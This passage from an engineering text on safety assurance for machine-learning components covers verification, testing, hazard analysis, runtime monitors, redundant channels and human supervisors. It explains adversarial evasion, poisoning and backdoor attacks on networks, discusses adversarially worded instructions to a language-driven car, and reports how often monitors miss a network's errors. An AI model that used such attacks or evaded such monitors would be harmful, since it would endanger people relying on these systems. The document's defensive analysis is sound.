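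Pictures that look alike to a person can be far apart by this measure. If a stop sign moves one pixel to the left, some pixels along its edge change from white to red, a much bigger change than ε usually allows. Snow, glare and a different viewing angle change the picture even more. Increasing ε does not solve the problem, because a large enough range around a picture of a 50 mph sign also contains pictures of a 60 mph sign, and a network that gave them all the same label would be wrong.

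A proof about individual pictures also does not give a failure rate. Pai's taxiway component has to confirm all but about 1 in 5,000 signs. Even if its developers proved local robustness for 98 per cent of their test pictures, they would still have to show that those pictures represent the signs an aircraft will meet, as they would with ordinary testing.

Formal verification comes closer to proving a real safety requirement when a network has a few inputs with physical meanings. The competition includes collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, which have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. Engineers can state requirements over ranges of distance, speed and angle, and try to prove that they hold for every value in those ranges. The landing detector that Banks and Ashmore imagined has four inputs, so its designers might prove that it never reports "landed" when the altimeter reads more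 than 200 feet and the airspeed is high. A new version of the competition's specification language also allows requirements that compare several runs of the same network, so the designers could try to prove that a higher altimeter reading never changes the output from "in the air" to "landed".

Even these proofs are about sensor readings, which may be wrong. Hawkins and colleagues note that formal methods are good at checking the core logic of software, but that it is difficult to assure that the mathematical model is valid, and that the methods do not deal with fitting software to hardware. A correct proof that Mars Polar Lander's software always shut down the engines when the sensors reported a touchdown would not have prevented the crash.

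### Testing with held-out data

Since proofs cover so little of perception, most evidence about a camera component has to come from testing. Developers use *held-out data*, such as the verification set, to estimate how often the model is wrong. This estimate addresses the requirement more directly than neuron coverage or local robustness does, but it holds only if the test pictures resemble those in service and each kind appears in a similar proportion.

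Suppose that a road-sign model misreads 1 per cent of signs in clear weather and 20 per cent in heavy rain, and that 2 per cent of the test pictures show heavy rain. The overall error rate in the test is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 1.4%

If the car then moves to a region where 40 per cent of its journeys are in heavy rain, the rate becomes

0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 20% = 8.6%

The model has not changed. Engineers who report errors separately for each kind of weather can redo this calculation for a new region, but only for conditions that somebody recorded and labelled. The test provides no estimate for inputs outside the operating conditions.

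Even a perfectly representative test set would have to be very large to support a claim of a very low failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say that critical systems typically need less than one failure in a billion demands, which testing alone cannot demonstrate. For conventional software, engineers supplement testing with a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible for machine learning, so they prefer designs that place as little trust as possible in the learned component.

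Tests on separate pictures also leave out what happens over time. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was wheeling her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), the car's sensors had detected her, but the software kept reclassifying her and starting again during the last five seconds before the collision. A test that scored each picture separately might have counted several of those classifications as correct, and would not have revealed that the car failed to brake in time.

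### What simulation can add

In a simulator, the car's response affects what happens next. If the car brakes, the next picture shows the pedestrian at a different distance, so engineers can test the learned component together with the tracking and braking software. They can also repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone.

NASA relied on simulation for its experiments with a modified F-15 fighter, in which a neural network adjusted the controls to compensate for damage. Ladkin quotes a 2010 paper by Nguyen and Jacklin that describes verifying such a network "over an exhaustive state space using the Monte Carlo simulation method". Monte Carlo simulation runs a model many times with randomly chosen conditions, so it cannot literally be exhaustive. Even 20 variables with 10 possible values each would give 10²⁰ combinations. Flight is also a relatively favourable case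 for simulation, because aircraft meet few of the obstacles and changing surfaces that ground vehicles do. To test a camera component, a simulator has to reproduce how the world looks as well as its physics.

A simulator can only produce the failures that its makers built into it, deliberately or by accident. If the simulated touchdown sensors on a lander never gave a false signal, a million simulated landings could succeed and the real one could still fail. To reveal the problem in simulation, somebody would have to know or suspect that unfolding the legs could trigger the sensors.

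Engineers can check a simulator by recreating real journeys in it and comparing the component's outputs on the real and simulated pictures. Ashmore and Banks suggest using the neuron measures to compare training and verification data, and the same comparison might also reveal simulated pictures that look realistic to a person but produce unusual activity in the network.

These checks need real recordings, which are scarcest for the crashes and near misses that make simulation attractive. A component's success in these simulations is therefore weak evidence of safety. A failure is more useful because engineers can try to reproduce it on a test track with a dummy pedestrian and, if the failure is real, correct the component before the car goes on the road.

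## Finding hazardous behaviour that nobody specified

Under principle 4, developers first have to find the hazardous behaviour that their requirements do not mention. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the principle with two cases. A Boeing 777 went back to using a broken accelerometer because of a side effect of a design decision, while a Patriot battery missed a Scud missile because of a mistake in development.

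### A forgotten fault and a rounding error

The 777 was climbing through about 38,000 feet when its display showed it close to its maximum speed and its stalling speed at the same time. The nose pitched up, and the indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots before the pilot disconnected the autopilot. *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report, explains why the unit that processed the accelerometers' readings no longer treated the broken one as failed after a restart. A maintenance computer had recorded the failure, but the unit's software did not check that record when it started up. The accelerometer had also failed in an unusual way, giving high readings instead of none.

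Engineers had tested the software against its specification, but no test combined such a failure with a restart and a second failure. Every version contained the error. In one early version, other functions happened to suppress it until engineers revised those functions in 1998 to make the unit easier to repair. The flight computer also compared the unit's readings with those of an independent one, which softened the first pitching movement. Boeing had kept this comparison even though analysis during development suggested that such faulty readings could not occur. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* uses the event to show how software that tolerates a fault can also hide it.

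The Patriot's fault was in its arithmetic. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains that the computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count with a precision of only 24 binary digits. (Hawkins and colleagues describe the conversion the wrong way round.) One tenth has no exact binary form, so each tick lost about 0.000000095 seconds. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, and the error grows to

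3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

By then the radar was looking for the Scud about 687 metres from the right place. The designers had expected crews to move the system often and run it for only a few hours at a time. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed the army that accuracy fell after eight hours. The army corrected the software, but the new version arrived the day after the attack. The army also warned crews about "very long run times", but did not specify a limit. The limit was about 20 hours, and the battery had been running for more than 100.

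No general rule about restarts would have prevented both failures, because restarting the Patriot would have reset its clock in about a minute, whereas restarting the 777's unit made the broken accelerometer available again. The two sources, side effects and mistakes, are also hard to separate. The ATSB calls the accelerometer fault a software error, and the Patriot's rounding did little harm until the army used the system in a way its designers had not expected. But the distinction is useful when searching for faults, because engineers look for side effects by asking what each design decision would do in unusual circumstances, and for mistakes by inspecting the code and its calculations. There is very little they can inspect in a trained network.

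### What hazard analysis finds in a simple detector

Engineers have several structured ways to ask what might go wrong. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which uses guide words such as "no" and "less". *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains the theory behind HAZOP that harm comes from deviations from what the designers intended. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers start with a single component, list the ways it can fail, and work out how each failure would affect the rest of the system.

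*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts name the losses they want to avoid, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and ask when each command would be unsafe. According to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), this extends the analysis beyond broken parts to design errors, human decisions and the way organisations are run. A command can be unsafe in four ways, which the table applies to a car in which a neural network looks for pedestrians and ordinary code applies the brakes.

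| How braking can be unsafe | Possible result | What the detector may have done |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not brake when it should | It hits someone crossing the road | Missed the person |
| The car brakes when it should not | The car behind runs into it | Reported a person on an advertising poster |
| The car brakes too early or too late | It has too little road left to stop | Recognised the person only at close range |
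| The car brakes for too long or not long enough | It releases the brakes with the person still ahead | Lost the person halfway through the stop |

Engineers can use the last row to write a requirement without knowing anything about the network. For example, they might require the car to keep braking for a set time after the detector loses a pedestrian.

The next step is to ask why each unsafe action might happen. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives the example of pilots who may be unreliable at checking distances. Engineers could add an automatic warning and then repeat the analysis with the warning included. If the brake's hand-written code released the pressure at the wrong moment, they could trace the error to a specific line and threshold. But when the detector misses a pedestrian, they can trace the error only as far as "misclassification", because the same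 code found the previous thousand pedestrians.

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, met this limit with an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. Applying the guide word "no" to the camera's data worked well: without pictures the vehicle may drift in the current, and engineers can add acoustic guidance or make it keep its distance when uncertainty is high. But a diagram of the vehicle's parts does not include the people who labelled the pictures or the choices made in training. Qi and colleagues therefore added two levels to the analysis, one for the network's development and one for its internal layers. At the development level, "less" means too little data and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. Guide words used this way lead to causes that somebody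 can act on, such as labelling mistakes and missing data.

Analysis at the level inside the network is less convincing. An analyst might conclude that one layer extracts the outline of the dock badly, but this locates the fault without explaining it. Training determined that layer's weights from all the examples together, so the remedy is probably still to change the data or retrain the network.

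*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Only two covered the development process as well as the system in operation, and none examined the model's internals. The paper's own extension of STPA, DeepSTPA, covers both development and the model's internals. The paper compares DeepSTPA with an earlier analysis of emergency braking mainly by how much of the control structure each covers, reasoning that including more control actions will reveal more unsafe ones. This is plausible, but a longer list of hazards may contain many trivial ones.

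The evidence is better for hazards outside the component. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an STPA of two learned systems, one that monitors drug prescriptions and one that recognises faces for the criminal justice system. In both cases, the analysts found previously unrecognised hazards in how the technology interacted with people and institutions.

### Outputs that are accurate and still dangerous

A detector can contribute to a hazard without making a mistake. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a car that keeps to its lane by measuring its distance from the lane markings. After roadworks, it may measure the distance to an old marking accurately and steer into the next lane. An engineer starting from a list of failures could overlook this, because the component did not fail. HAZOP has a similar weakness if the analysts take "measure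 the distance to the marking" as the design intent.

Smith and colleagues therefore sort hazardous outputs by whether they were accurate and whether developers had seen that kind of performance in validation. Their example of an accurate but unexpected output comes from a drone that has learned by trial and error to avoid collisions. Banking left often works, and the drone earned rewards for it in training. But when two aircraft meet head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right. If the drone banks left and the other pilot obeys the rules, the two aircraft turn towards the same side and may collide.

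The classification affects what engineers do next. They can prevent much of the expected kind during development, for example by adding pictures of old lane markings. Smith and colleagues think engineers will have to rely more on detecting the unexpected kind in service. The scheme assumes that engineers can set a threshold beyond which an output becomes unsafe. Setting one is fairly easy for a distance in metres but much harder for a label such as "pedestrian".

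### Causes particular to learning

A model can use anything in its training data that helps predict the right answer, including things that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose every stop sign in a data set stands beside a white line painted across the road. The model may learn to rely partly on the line, then miss a stop sign when snow covers the line. Held-out pictures from the same streets contain the same lines, so the model's test score would not reveal the problem.

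Deleting a suspect feature may not help. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss developers who remove race from the data to prevent racial bias, but the model then finds a substitute, such as a person's postcode. They suggest that assigning race at random during training may work better, although the postcode would still carry the same information. For the stop signs, developers could collect pictures of signs without lines, but only if somebody first suspects that the model is relying on the lines.

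Inputs unlike the training data cause a different problem, because the network produces an answer anyway. A typical classifier calculates a score z for each label and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

share of label i = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a road-sign model that can answer only "stop", "30 mph" or "50 mph" is shown a picture of a cow. If its scores for the three labels are 4, 1 and 0, softmax converts them to 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent, which looks like 94 per cent confidence that the cow is a stop sign. Softmax compares the labels only with each other, so a high percentage does not mean that the picture resembles anything in the training data. An engineer who assumed that the model would report low confidence in unfamiliar conditions could therefore miss a hazard.

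Attackers can also alter inputs deliberately. In the underwater study, Qi and colleagues list *evasion* attacks, which change the input in service, alongside data poisoning and *backdoor* attacks, which make a model misbehave when it receives a particular trigger. A single weighted sum shows why a barely visible change can be enough. Let the score be

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a brightness between 0 and 1. If an attacker may change each x by at most ε, the largest possible change in s is

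ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If every weight has a size of 0.01 and the attacker changes each of a picture's 150,528 brightness values by 2 levels out of 256, the score can move by about 11.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.03. Practical networks are more complicated than a single sum, but those made of ReLU neurons behave like one over a small enough range of inputs. Testers who add random noise to pictures are therefore unlikely to find the changes that an attacker could calculate after capturing the vehicle and reading its weights.

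Design choices can also interact. Suppose developers shrink the camera's pictures so that the network runs faster, and later decide that the car must recognise signs from further away. Each choice is reasonable, but a distant sign may now cover too few pixels to read. McCloskey and colleagues suggest tracking such dependencies, which could become a lot of work, since even 20 decisions form 190 pairs. The effort may be worthwhile, because the engineers who made the 777's unit easier to repair had no record that the functions they were changing also suppressed an error. But a map of dependencies would have helped them only if somebody had already noticed that connection.

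### Hazards in the hardware

Some hazardous behaviour comes from the physical device on which a program runs, rather than from the data or the weights. This device, with its fixed features, is the program's *substrate*. Ashmore and Sharp doubt that anyone could write complete requirements for a substrate, because a chip supports many programs that each use only part of it, and because its behaviour depends on physics down to the transistor, where a cosmic ray can corrupt a stored value. So, as well as asking three questions about the program, they ask how a developer's expectations of the device might be wrong, using a fixed set of prompts much as HAZOP uses guide words.

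Some prompts concern behaviour that "could be, but isn't", where the device can do what the developer expects but is not doing it at the time. The influence responsible may be static or dynamic, depending on whether it can change while the program runs, and may come from inside or outside the device. Other prompts concern behaviour that "could never be", where the developer expects something the device cannot do because of experience with other devices, misleading documentation or differences between the development and operational systems.

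Engineers can often correct a "could be, but isn't" problem by changing the device's settings, but they can't use settings to add a capability the chip lacks. The Patriot error was a missing capability, since a program using the computer's ordinary arithmetic could not get more than 24 bits of precision.

The object-recognition network in Ashmore and Sharp's example runs on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, an off-the-shelf chip that combines a 512-core graphics processor, an eight-core conventional processor and two neural-network accelerators.

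| Prompt | What it raises for the Jetson chip |
|---|---|
| Initialisation (static, internal) | Developers should document and justify the settings, including debugging features and updates to the chip's built-in code |
| Interference (dynamic, internal) | Settings may change while the program runs, and other programs may compete with it |
| Integration (static, external) | Engineers may need separate processing channels on separate chips |
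| Environment (dynamic, external) | Active sensors on this vehicle and others nearby may disturb the chip, especially on a crowded street |
| Experience | A developer may not know which of the chip's processors will run the program |
| Documentation | The chip may have undocumented features, and its manual may contain errors |
| Development | Developers may use the graphics processor, while the vehicle uses an accelerator |
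| Malicious activity | Someone may have hidden a harmful circuit in the chip |

Several of these could produce the unsafe braking in the earlier table. For example, if another program ties up the memory, the detector may find the pedestrian correctly but report it too late. An analyst who looked only at the network's accuracy would miss the delay.

The hardest case is a circuit hidden in a chip with malicious intent. A developer who buys a finished chip has little influence over its design and little information about its internals, so Ashmore and Sharp consider it extremely difficult to keep such a circuit out. If the circuit stops the chip, engineers can treat that like any other hardware failure, and a separate channel may reveal corrupted results. Information leaks are harder to prevent, and Ashmore and Sharp suggest designing the rest of the vehicle as though the chip were untrustworthy.

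Ashmore and Sharp compared their hardware topics with existing guidance. Nine of the ten objectives in an aviation paper on multi-core processors matched at least one topic, whereas only two of the 19 objectives that the Safety-Critical Systems Club had published for computation in autonomous systems matched any. They warn against reading much into such simple comparisons, but the second suggests that guidance on learned software contains little about hardware. The prompts only show engineers where to look, so a team could discuss all eight and still miss the undocumented feature that matters.

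### When a vehicle takes instructions in ordinary language

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and produces driving actions. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, analyse one such system, SimLingo, which drives a car in a simulator. If a passenger tells the car to reverse without noticing someone standing behind it, the car creates a hazard by obeying.

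Yu and colleagues start with the car industry's usual hazard analysis. They list five functions, such as reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and being at an intersection. For each situation, they ask what would happen if a function failed, and rate how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. The instruction "reverse" is harmless in an empty car park but could be fatal in a busy one, so a list of forbidden instructions would not be enough.

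The usual analysis considers only hazardous events, so a car that refused every instruction would pass. Yu and colleagues therefore add "safe events", which record what should happen when the car accepts a safe instruction. They do this because, they say, SimLingo has to reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points in the simulator. There is a stronger reason on a real road, where a passenger may shout "stop" after seeing a cyclist the camera has missed, and refusing that instruction could be as dangerous as obeying an unsafe one.

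Limiting the analysis to nine situations makes it manageable, but people may still say anything to the car. A passenger might ask it to "squeeze past" a lorry, or someone might word an instruction so that a dangerous manoeuvre sounds routine. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and adversarial wording to future work. A military vehicle would also have to deal with forged orders.

Bloomfield and Rushby think that realistic hazard analysis is feasible for AI systems with a specific function, although it may need new methods. For general-purpose language models, analysts would have to consider every task and setting, so limiting a system to one function helps. They also suggest imagining how an incompetent or malicious person would behave in the system's place. They argue Microsoft could have anticipated that users would teach its chatbot Tay to post racist messages, which took less than a day.

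For a car, an analyst might imagine a nervous learner driver with an impatient passenger. This would quickly suggest instructions to overtake on a bend or speed up at a yellow light, but it would not reveal an instruction that the model would misunderstand but any human driver would not.

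## Limiting the harm with monitors, separate channels and human supervisors

Principle 4 requires developers to find and mitigate hazardous behaviour. No analysis will list every mistake a trained network can make, so with a learned component they also have to allow for hazardous behaviour they failed to find. They do this by designing the rest of the system so that a mistake does less harm.

### How a simple component supervises a learned one

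Simplex, a widely used design, began as a way to try out new controllers safely. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the system. The safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the high-performance one, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to the design. For example, if a learned component flies a drone on a survey, the safe controller may only be able to stop the drone and bring it home.

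Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an uncrewed aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a set volume of airspace. The monitor reads the aircraft's position from an ordinary navigation system and does not need to know why the network chose a course. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone flies towards the boundary at v = 20 metres per second. Checking and switching take t = 0.5 seconds, the safe controller can slow the drone at a = 4 metres per second squared, and the measured position may be wrong by e = 5 metres. The monitor has to switch when the distance to the boundary falls to

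d = vt + v²/(2a) + e = 10 + 50 + 5 = 65 metres

At twice the speed the distance is 225 metres. The monitor has to predict whether the drone will cross the boundary, because waiting until the drone reaches it would always be too late. For systems that move in more complicated ways, engineers can use *real-time reachability*, which calculates the states the system could enter next and has to finish within the available computing time.

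That time can be short. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares the speed of several monitors with that of a learned driving model that produces ten plans a second. A monitor that must approve each plan before the car acts on it has at most a tenth of a second, so a slower monitor can't be used, however accurate it is.

Even simpler protections include watchdog timers and limiters. A *watchdog timer* raises an error if the software doesn't send it a signal within each set interval, which detects a program that has crashed or is stuck in a loop. A *limiter* caps an output, for instance by preventing a valve from opening beyond a certain point. If every output within the cap is safe, nobody has to detect the network's mistakes. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK's nuclear regulator, points out that a random number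 generator behind the same cap would be just as safe. Developers therefore still have to show that the learned component is worth having.

Rupert (2022), in *Certification Considerations for Flight Critical Complex Non-traditionally Developed Software*, asks whether developers could apply only such measures and forgo certifying the AI itself. For the drone and its boundary, they nearly could, but they would still have to certify the navigation system, the monitor and the safe controller. These measures also address only one hazard, because a drone that stays inside its airspace can still hit another aircraft there.

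### What tests of monitors have found

Monitoring a camera component is harder than comparing a position with a boundary, because the monitor has to judge whether the network is right about an image, usually without knowing the right answer. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there.

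One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operating conditions. Another measured four simple properties of each image, including brightness and saturation, and rejected images with values that were rare in the training data. The last compared the network's internal values with those recorded in training when the network's output was correct. The table gives the results as percentages of all images, except in the last column, which is calculated from the others.

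| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Values inside the network | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three together | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 41 per cent of all the images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the errors, so a pilot who relied on the accepted images would have met errors nearly as often as with no monitor. The monitor of the network's internal values caught the most errors relative to the number of images it rejected, catching a fifth of the errors while rejecting about a tenth of the images. This measure does not fully assess the first monitor,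 which is supposed to reject images from outside the operating conditions even when the network handles them correctly.

Dario and colleagues then corrupted the images. With the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of images, and the monitor of image properties rejected every one. In moderate fog, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors but also rejected most of the images the network got right. With a moderate frosted blur, the network was wrong on 39 per cent of images, and the monitor caught fewer than a sixth of these errors. A monitor that works well against one disturbance can therefore fail against another that looks at least as serious. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use, though they deliberately chose a simple method for the image properties.

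A more elaborate monitor did better at a narrower task. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor trained to predict when a detector will miss a person. It compares the detector's internal values with those of a second, general-purpose vision network, and treats disagreement as a warning. The detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in 2,693 ordinary photographs. With the monitor set for an intended false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the images the monitor accepted. With four other methods in place of this monitor, it found between 65 and 69 per cent.

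Even so, the detector missed about one person in six in images that the monitor had passed as safe. It found 71.4 per cent of people in pictures of rain, snow and fog, and an average of 34.2 per cent across six unfamiliar kinds of image. Bad weather matters for a car, although some of the unfamiliar kinds, such as cartoons and tattoos, hardly do.

This monitor is also a trained network, so assuring it poses the same problems as assuring the detector. Adelard advises engineers not to rely heavily on monitors to recognise inputs unlike the training data and not to treat a network's confidence value as a probability.

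### Two channels and the causes they share

Engineers can build two components that do the same job in different ways, rather than rely on judging whether one is right. At Sizewell B, either the computerised primary protection system or the hard-wired secondary can shut down the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that the primary has about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it tests its own hardware. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the primary was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary is there to shut down the reactor if the primary fails.

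If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in

1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 demands

A shared cause changes this figure drastically. Let p be each channel's probability of failure, and β the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting both channels. Then, approximately,

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail |
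|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 demands |
| 1 per cent | Once in about 90,000 |
| 10 per cent | Once in about 10,000 |
| All | Once in 1,000 |

A common cause in 1 per cent of failures makes the pair about 11 times less reliable than if its channels failed independently. Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* describes an informal practice of taking a cautious failure probability for each channel and multiplying the two. But if each channel fails once in 10,000 demands and assessors assume once in 1,000, their product of one in a million holds only if less than about 1 per cent of failures have a common cause.

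Channels can also fail together without sharing a fault, because some demands are harder than others. Heavy fog, for example, could easily be a difficult demand for two camera systems. Suppose one demand in 100 is difficult, and each channel fails on a tenth of the difficult demands and on no others. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands overall, but both fail together once in 10,000.

At Sizewell B, each protection system has four identical channels and acts when two of them agree. This protects well against a broken part but not against a design mistake that all four share. *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) reports that common-cause failures, not random ones, limited the reliability that engineers could claim for each system. The secondary system also covered fewer faults. At the design stage, a minister told Parliament that it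 would protect against only the "less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). In a rarer accident the reactor would depend on the primary system alone, so engineers could not multiply the two systems' failure probabilities. The Independent reported before the station opened that government safety advisers doubted whether the secondary system was a sufficient back-up.

Redundant computers have failed together in practice. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, describe the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket, which carried two identical navigation units running identical software. The active unit shut down when a number grew too large for the software, and the backup had already shut down for the same reason. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost at once as it touched down at Taipei, and the aircraft lost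 its spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. Its software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights with no other known failure of this kind.

Writing separate versions of the software helps, but less than it would if the versions failed independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students wrote programs to the same requirements, and the programs shared more faults than chance would explain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. They also found substantial common failure, although diversity again helped somewhat.

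Two learned channels share further causes of failure. Retraining a network with the examples in a different order produces a different model, but Adelard warns that the effect is unpredictable and that both models can still fail because of wrong or missing training data. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. The same painted picture is unlikely to fool both a laser sensor and a camera, though fog can impair both. Developers also need to measure how much a second detector adds, and *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes metrics for this.

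Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply without assuming that failures are independent. It needs a second channel so simple that it may contain no dangerous faults at all, which they call "possibly perfect". Let p be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and q the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. A perfect channel never fails, so both can fail only if the simple one is imperfect, and

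P(both fail) ≤ p × q

With p at 1 in 1,000 and q at 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. It holds even if an imperfect simple channel fails on exactly the same demands as the complex one. Assessors still have to estimate p and q, and their doubts about the two may be connected. Because either channel can shut down the reactor, adding a second one also makes unnecessary shutdowns more likely.

### Relying on the architecture instead of the network

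Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same reasoning to AI. Since nobody understands a trained network well enough to justify strong confidence in it, they want the safety argument to rely as little as possible on the network and as much as possible on the simple, conventionally built components around it. They welcome efforts to train and test networks better, but do not think such efforts amount to assurance.

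They also recommend several layers of protection, as in a nuclear power station, where an ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system returns it to safe operation if it approaches a dangerous state, and a shutdown system acts as a last resort. In a car, the middle layer could be a second learned system used only for safety, and the last could be a conventional emergency brake. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would stop the car violently when it detected an obstruction, but the middle layer could have changed lanes earlier. If the middle layer fails, the brake has to act more often, so the middle layer needs only modest assurance.

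A monitor works well if ordinary instruments can measure the danger. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a nuclear plant, where engineers set limits on pressure, temperature and flow, so they don't need to sense the core in detail. A self-driving car's monitor needs the positions of pedestrians. If it takes them from the neural network's own list of objects, even a flawless monitor will let the car drive on when the network has missed a pedestrian.

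A monitor with its own radar avoids that problem but covers only some of the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a study that needed 37 categories to classify 5.9 million accidents. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. The monitor may not need to recognise every kind of accident, because a car has few emergency responses, mainly braking and swerving. But it still has to detect the danger in time and choose the right response.

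The fatal Uber collision in Tempe suggests that a cruder monitor could help. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but the software kept reclassifying her and so failed to predict her path. A monitor that only checked whether something solid was moving into the car's path would not have had to classify her. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest such a monitor, with a generous safety margin around every object, but say that even this is hard to assure credibly. Such a monitor would also brake for more things that pose no danger.

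Banks and Ashmore's warning that containment can cancel the benefits of learning applies here. Adelard similarly points out that if a conventional component could work out the right output for every input, developers would use it instead of the network. Monitors are most useful where an answer is easier to check than to find. For example, engineers could test a network's proposed sequence of control actions on a simulated copy of a plant before using it on the real one. The network may then fail often without doing harm, provided that the simulation reveals the failures.

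Developers can sometimes change the task so that a simple monitor is enough. A driverless shuttle on a fenced track does not need to recognise pedestrians in traffic, but it can run only on that track. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest fitting several simple monitors, each for a narrow set of conditions, such as radar with emergency braking for dense traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control for motorways. Each monitor could intervene less crudely, but the car would need another component to recognise the current conditions, and that component would also need assurance.

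### When the supervisor is a person

A conventional component can rarely take over a learned component's whole task, so Adelard expects the fallback in nuclear applications usually to be a person. People can rescue failing systems. When the A330's computers failed at Taipei, for example, the crew quickly applied full manual braking and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. But it helped that they were already concentrating on the landing and that the manual brakes still worked.

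Drivers of partly automated cars are often doing something else when the car alerts them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that the mean takeover time varied between studies from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. At 30 metres per second, a normal motorway speed, a car covers about 82 metres in the average time and almost 600 in the longest mean time. Drivers respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they are busy with another task, especially a mentally demanding one. Times measured in real cars can also differ substantially from those in simulators, so an engineer can't simply allow drivers the average of 2.72 seconds.

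The car can also request a takeover only if it has detected a problem. If a network misses a pedestrian and no monitor detects the error, the supervisor has to spot it unaided. This requires *situational awareness*, an up-to-date understanding of the surroundings and of what the system is doing. The Uber car's human supervisor was looking away from the road until about a second before the collision.

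Supervisors find it harder to stay alert as the component improves. If it makes one dangerous mistake in 1,000 hours, a supervisor who watches it for 30 hours a week will see one about every eight months. Long uneventful shifts are tiring and give the supervisor little practice at taking over. Frequent false alarms are also a problem. If a monitor gave needless warnings for nearly a third of a landing system's images, as in Dario and colleagues' test, pilots would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

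Supervisors also have to know which mistakes to expect. A network can fail on a picture that looks easy to a human, and a supervisor who has watched a detector find hundreds of pedestrians may not expect it to miss the next one, especially if that one is in plain view. Adelard adds that retraining can introduce new errors that seem unrelated to the change, so supervisors' experience of one version may mislead them about the next. Some wrong outputs are also so plausible that the supervisor has no reason to investigate.

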